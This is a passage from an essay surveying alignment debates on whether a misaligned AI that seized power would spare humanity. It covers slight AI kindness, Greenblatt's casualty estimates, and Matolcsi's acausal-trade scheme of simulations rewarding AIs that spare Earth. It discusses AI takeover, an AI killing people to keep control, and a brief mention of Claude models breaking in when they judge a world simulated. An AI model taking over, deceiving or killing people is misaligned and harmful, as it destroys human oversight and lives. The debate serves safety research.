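His objection is also weaker against leaving a hole in a Dyson shell than against granting wishes. Vladimir Nesov suggested in the same discussion that the simplest version of pseudokindness is to leave the weaker party alone. An AI can do that without working out what anyone really wants. But it couldn't leave people entirely alone if they could still build a rival AI, and once it restricted them, it would have to decide what to let them keep.

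Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive an AI's reflection. As it grew more powerful, it might see no reason to favour the minds that happen to exist over better ones it could create, or it might find that "agent" and "preference" were confused ideas. He compared this with the way people stopped providing for sky gods because they came to think that the concept of a god did not describe anything real, not because they had become harsher.

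Christiano took this partly as a prediction about humans, and did not believe that people who thought for longer would discard 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. Greenblatt also found it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would let people die who wanted to live. The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks, because people who want to go on living will still exist after an AI has improved its concepts. Habryka may be right that nobody can predict where an AI's reflection would lead, but that is a poor reason to be nearly certain that no kindness would remain.

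Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, that chapter covers why an AI wouldn't leave humanity alone in such a big universe. A companion page, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, answers the argument from slight kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that picking up wants from whatever one reads is a human quirk, and they doubt that AIs will share it. Even if an AI did acquire a faint want for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other wants to distort it. They compare such an AI to humans who care about preserving nature but, given the power, would probably remove the larvae that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

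They offer a list of ways in which slight caring could go wrong:

- The AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It copies everyone's brain into a simulated world and leaves them there, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

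Yudkowsky and Soares present these cases as illustrations and expect no AI to care even this much. The list is good evidence that few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future. It is weaker evidence that everyone dies, because people survive in several of the cases, even if only as software that has no use for sunlight. Christiano was arguing about whether people would survive, and much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how good people's lives must be for humanity to count as spared.

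### Fates worse than death

Yudkowsky contributed briefly to the 2023 exchange. He said he sometimes mentions that humans might be stored and sold to aliens a billion years later, which he said covers most of the relevant hopes and fears without leading the public into ideas he doesn't expect them to reason about well. The critic who had complained about Christiano's absence from the essay replied that readers should give less weight to a writer who filters arguments this way. Soares considered adding a footnote to his own warnings saying that "everyone dies" did not rule out someone later running a copy of a person's mind.

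Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes on these questions, suggested that an AI with a trillionth of human-like kindness might also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering, or of arbitrary power over others. Dai thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, it might be better if such an AI killed everyone. Christiano answered that he had set spite aside from the start, and was only disputing the claim that AIs would care too little either way to leave humans alive.

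That keeps his argument consistent but does not remove the problem. If a mind with many wants has many chances to be kind, it also has many chances to be cruel, and cruelty can take as few resources as kindness. Someone who relies on human nature alone has to accept both possibilities. The best reason to expect more kindness than cruelty is that developers reward kind behaviour and try to train out cruel behaviour.

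### How many people would die?

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and called takeover a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't. He objected that insisting on near-certain death adds little to the case against takeover and makes those who do it look unreasonable.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research reach a similar level of danger by a longer route. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, and considers three ways that people might die:

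- **Industrial expansion.** He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a small motive isn't enough. He also gives a 30 per cent chance to a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. After some adjustment, he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15 per cent.
- **The takeover itself.** AIs might kill people to win or to keep control. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.
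- **A wish to harm or remake people.** He gives this a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

Together these make extinction about 25 per cent likely. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected toll is roughly half of humanity. A trace of kindness helps mainly with the first cause. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humans might still kill most of them if that made its takeover safer.

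His figures estimate the chance that people survive, not the chance that Earth keeps its sunlight. He counts people as survivors if they live in shelters on a ruined planet or agree to become software. He counts them as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, which would often include the warped humans that Soares came to take more seriously. The chance that Earth goes dark must be higher than his estimate of the chance of extinction from industrial expansion, because an AI could save the people and still use the light.

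The 85 per cent also includes AIs that spare humans because someone else rewards them for it, and Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the total comes from each source. The reader who proposed the points for people and stars put the chance of an AI caring for its own reasons at about 1 per cent, and the chance of it having any motive to spare humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This reader argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about humans in a way that survived superintelligence would probably have prevented the takeover too. That is a good reason to doubt that developers will build kindness in, but Christiano argues that it could arise by accident, as he thinks it did in humans.

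## Could the chance of being in a simulation persuade an AI to spare Earth?

An AI without any kindness might leave Earth alone if it suspected that it was in a simulation whose operators would reward restraint. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined a rogue AI about to turn Earth into computers to calculate something to 400 decimal places. He hoped to deter it by making it doubt whether what it saw was real, and gave this a low but non-zero chance of working. Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addressed a hostile AI directly, arguing that it had practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggested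 that an AI might spare its makers in case aliens or simulators later judged it.

An AI that fears judgement needs some idea of what the judge wants before that fear could persuade it to spare Earth. Thinking that a world is simulated can just as easily make an AI careless with it, as in the break-ins by Claude models.

### The schemes that Soares rejected

Nate Soares argued against several hopes of this kind in a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Some theories of rational choice tell an agent to consider that others may predict its actions. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two agents that can predict each other may cooperate, because each expects that if it betrays, the other will too.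 Some people concluded that a superintelligence reasoning this way would be friendly to humans.

Soares replies that such an agent cooperates only when it gains by doing so. If it played against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would betray the rock, because the rock would do the same thing either way. People who build a misaligned AI by mistake are like the rock, because they release the AI whether or not it will repay them. The AI therefore gains nothing by repaying them. To make a bargain, they would have to understand its mind well enough to release it only if it would keep its word. Soares thinks people who understood it that well could build an aligned AI instead.

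He also rejects several schemes that use simulations. People today couldn't fool a superintelligence with a simulation, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation they could run. It also wouldn't work to ask the AI for half the universe and promise to reward simulated copies of it out of that half. If the reward were 1 per cent of the universe, an AI that accepted would end up with 51 per cent instead of the 100 per cent it could keep by refusing. Threatening the copies would fail too, he argues, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them.

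### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi accepts these points but thinks Soares missed a better scheme, in which the reward comes from a civilisation that never lost control of its own universe:

1. A civilisation much like ours builds an aligned superintelligence and gains control of a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building dangerous AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that can take over the world but hasn't yet made itself much smarter. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the civilisation can use real planets under a false sky with fake stars.
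3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches. To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone building a rival, leave humans unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes able to find out whether its world is real.
4. An AI that passes gets ten planets outside the simulation. One that fails gets at most a server to run on.

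An AI that has taken over the real Earth doesn't know whether it is taking this test. Suppose it values every planet equally and thinks it has a probability *p* of being in such a simulation. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets if it is, and loses it one planet if it isn't. It should therefore spare Earth if

*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1,

which is true whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI may later become sure that its world is real, but by then it has already bound itself. If it could investigate first, it would bind itself only when it was in a simulation, and the real Earth would get nothing.

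Matolcsi suggests reducing the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed. An AI that killed everyone but kept their minds running on a computer would get only two planets, because he wants people to stay physically alive. These deductions would give the AI a reason to let sunlight reach Earth, which a trillionth of kindness would not.

He thought he could get a better deal from an AI that cared only about its own survival. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an aligned successor, and give it a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it only left humans alone. After reading the comments, he agreed that this deal would probably fail, because other simulators could make the same AI rival offers.

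### Who pays for Earth?

The proposal amounts to acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The AI spares Earth because it predicts that successful civilisations reward AIs that do so, and those civilisations offer the reward because they predict that AIs will respond to it. Matolcsi uses the word "bamboozle" in his title, but he says there is no trick, because people in luckier worlds give up resources to save people in unluckier ones. Both sides can gain because the AI sees Earth as one planet among many, while plenty of humans would give up ten distant planets to save it. Unlike in ordinary trade, the humans on Earth need not own anything the AI wants.

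An AI that cares about the total number of planets it gets across all possible worlds doesn't need to ask which world it is in. Suppose that civilisations succeed in a fraction *q* of worlds, that each successful one pays out a total of *T*, and that sparing humans costs each victorious AI *c*. If all the worlds are the same size, a policy of sparing humans pays when

*q* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

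The number of simulations doesn't appear in this condition. A million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth the same to the AI as one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. Soares and Oliver Habryka both objected that the simulations therefore added nothing to the argument. Matolcsi agreed that this was true for an ideal reasoner, but wanted many simulations in case the AI was less sophisticated and simply responded to the odds of being in one. This precaution is sensible because we can't assume that the first AI to take over will use acausal reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if such reasoning is the best way to maximise expected value, agents that use it won't necessarily gain more resources than others.

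### How often would a civilisation succeed?

Soares's most serious objection is that *q* may be tiny. On one interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into branches, and the resources traded for our Earth would come from branches where humanity succeeded. But someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance needn't think that it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, just as you can call a coin under a cup fifty-fifty when it has already landed and you haven't looked. Soares suspects that the outcome is already nearly fixed. He imagines that success might take 75 lucky coin flips, which would happen in about one branch in 4 × 10²². The survivors would then struggle to get the losers even one star if they traded everything they had.

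Matolcsi answered that the count doesn't have to start today, because a civilisation that split from ours 200 years ago could make the same offer. Soares replied that people in a branch that split off recently have the most reason to care about us, but almost all of them die when we do. In his view, people in more distant branches survive more often, but they have far more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

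Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt also thought that the figure of 75 flips was hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Quantum chance helped determine whether Soares would exist. If his work reduces the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, small chance events must be able to change the odds by about that much, which is vastly more than one in 4 × 10²². Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough starting 50 years ago. He still guessed that they wouldn't be enough starting from today in a world that was otherwise doomed, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

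Greenblatt suggested that alien civilisations could insure one another. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing to their own AI, and each agrees to use some of its resources to save the others if it survives. The chance that everyone lives rises from one in eight to seven in eight. Soares thought that the more competent civilisations would decline, just as people would not want to share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined the pool at the age of ten, and that civilisations might likewise honour an agreement they would have made before they knew how competent they were.

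The example depends heavily on the planets' chances being independent. If alignment is too hard for any civilisation like ours, they all fail and nobody is left to reward the AI. Greenblatt doubted that failures would be so closely linked, and expected more than one in a thousand similar civilisations to survive even in quite bad cases. A later LessWrong post, *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* (2025), suggests in its title that civilisations randomise, which would make them less alike.

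Habryka accepted the logic of acausal trade but objected to treating it as a separate source of hope, because only worlds where alignment succeeds can offer anything in exchange. Trade can spread the benefits of alignment to other worlds, but it still depends on alignment succeeding somewhere. He also thought that a successful civilisation might prefer to recreate Earth in its own universe, which would probably be easier than trading with an AI elsewhere to get one back.

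### Which AIs, and which simulators?

The survivors would also have to offer something the AI wanted. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and survivors would have trouble working out which of them had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answered that they could simulate the creation of many AIs and reward each with what it wants. If one in a thousand victorious AIs wants obelisks, about one in a thousand of the AIs that the survivors reward should want them too. Each kind of AI gets less in total, but it also has to spare fewer Earths, so the bargain is just as good.

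Some AIs might want things that nobody should give them. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute. For example, an AI that loves hunting foxes could get extra planets if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing. He accepted that there might be no decent compromise with some AIs.

Another difficulty is that simulators might want something other than human survival. Soares asked why they wouldn't reward an AI for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in Earth's history, though he can't rule out that an AI would think of too many other candidates. One commenter asked whether humans should then stop mistreating crows, in case the simulators were descended from crows in another history. Matolcsi replied that no crow had ever feared losing to the primates and wished for a bargain like this, whereas people who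 lived through the arrival of AI might remember fearing that they would lose to it.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suggested that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own, in which its younger self was free to ignore humans. If it ran enough of them, the young AI would no longer expect a reward for sparing Earth. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources, but rewarding the AIs in them takes many. An AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one, so it would offer smaller rewards than humans who value Earth far more than that.

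### Would the survivors keep their promise?

Survivors might find better uses for ten planets. Soares guessed that one big universe full of good lives is worth more than two universes half the size, in which case the survivors would lose by giving up resources for a second one. Matolcsi said that only a few survivors would have to disagree. He was also annoyed that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children might refuse to give up a billionth of a future universe to prevent it.

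Wei Dai thought nobody alive today could make a binding promise of this kind. He compared it to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep a solemn vow to spend one hundred-millionth of the money. Dai doubted the comparison would hold, because people whose values grew in proportion to their resources would care more about losing that fraction than a rich adult does now.

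The bargain can still work if the AI doubts that the simulators will reward it, but *p* must be higher. If the AI thinks the chance of a reward is only 50 per cent, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6. Matolcsi softened his pledge after other commenters warned that acausal bargains might expose people to blackmail. He now promises to support the scheme, and to devote a significant part of his resources to it if necessary, unless some unknown reason against it turns up.

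### The cost of delay

If sparing Earth delays an AI's expansion into space, the AI may lose much more than one planet. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that the AI would lose three galaxies for each year of delay, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Expanding aliens might claim more, so Matolcsi uses an upper limit of one part in a hundred million.

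An AI that cared about this would not accept ten planets in return for three galaxies. Matolcsi would therefore raise the offer to about one ten-millionth of the survivors' resources. That is ten times his upper limit for the loss from a year's delay, so the threshold for *p* is 1/11 again. He also thinks the delay might not matter much, because a sensible AI would want time to make sure its successors shared its goals before sending them to other galaxies.

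Because this loss is larger, how often civilisations succeed matters far more. If only one in a billion did, compensating for a year's delay would take a fifth of each survivor's universe on Ord's figure, and ten universes on Matolcsi's upper limit. Greenblatt's later estimate that the delay would probably be under a month would divide both amounts by at least twelve. The bargain then looks feasible on Ord's figure, but would still take most of a universe on Matolcsi's upper limit.

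The AI would also face this loss early, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations will do. Greenblatt thought ordinary acausal trade might fail for this reason, and that clear promises from humanity and others might then be necessary. Habryka added that waiting would give someone time to build a rival AI, so the first AI would risk its victory as well as some galaxies.

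### Where the two sides ended

Soares and Matolcsi argued longest over whether survivors could simulate the right AIs. Soares thought there were so many possible AIs that almost all the simulated ones would never have existed in reality, so a real AI could be confident it wasn't one of them. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares changed his mind and said publicly that his argument had been wrong. If the simulations are convincing and the AI can't tell its own case from a simulated one, it should accept the trade. Simulators could also watch real alien species until one was about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI instead of inventing one.

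Soares rejected the hopeful conclusion. He argued that the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens, who could skip the simulation and openly offer an AI a star in exchange for its makers. Some might buy humans out of kindness or to honour an insurance agreement, and he conceded that the share honouring such an agreement was not vanishingly small. Others would have strange purposes. When a commenter later questioned his concession, Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence might be very hard in practice, but said that aliens could still buy people. Such a sale might save copies of human minds without saving Earth's sunlight. Matolcsi still wanted the simulations because they could influence an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach.

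Greenblatt thought that kindness was more likely than trade to save humanity, but that insurance schemes had a reasonable chance of mattering too.

Matolcsi doesn't think his proposal makes a takeover safe. An AI might dismiss the argument and prefer to keep Earth for itself rather than seek a reward from simulators it has never seen. Even an AI that accepted the bargain might kill a great many people while taking over, because losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter little compared with a better chance of winning the universe. He writes that it probably wouldn't attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win. He shares Christiano's view of how deadly a takeover could be. He concludes that people should stop assigning a probability above 80 per cent to AI killing literally everyone, unless they can explain why his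 argument is wrong.
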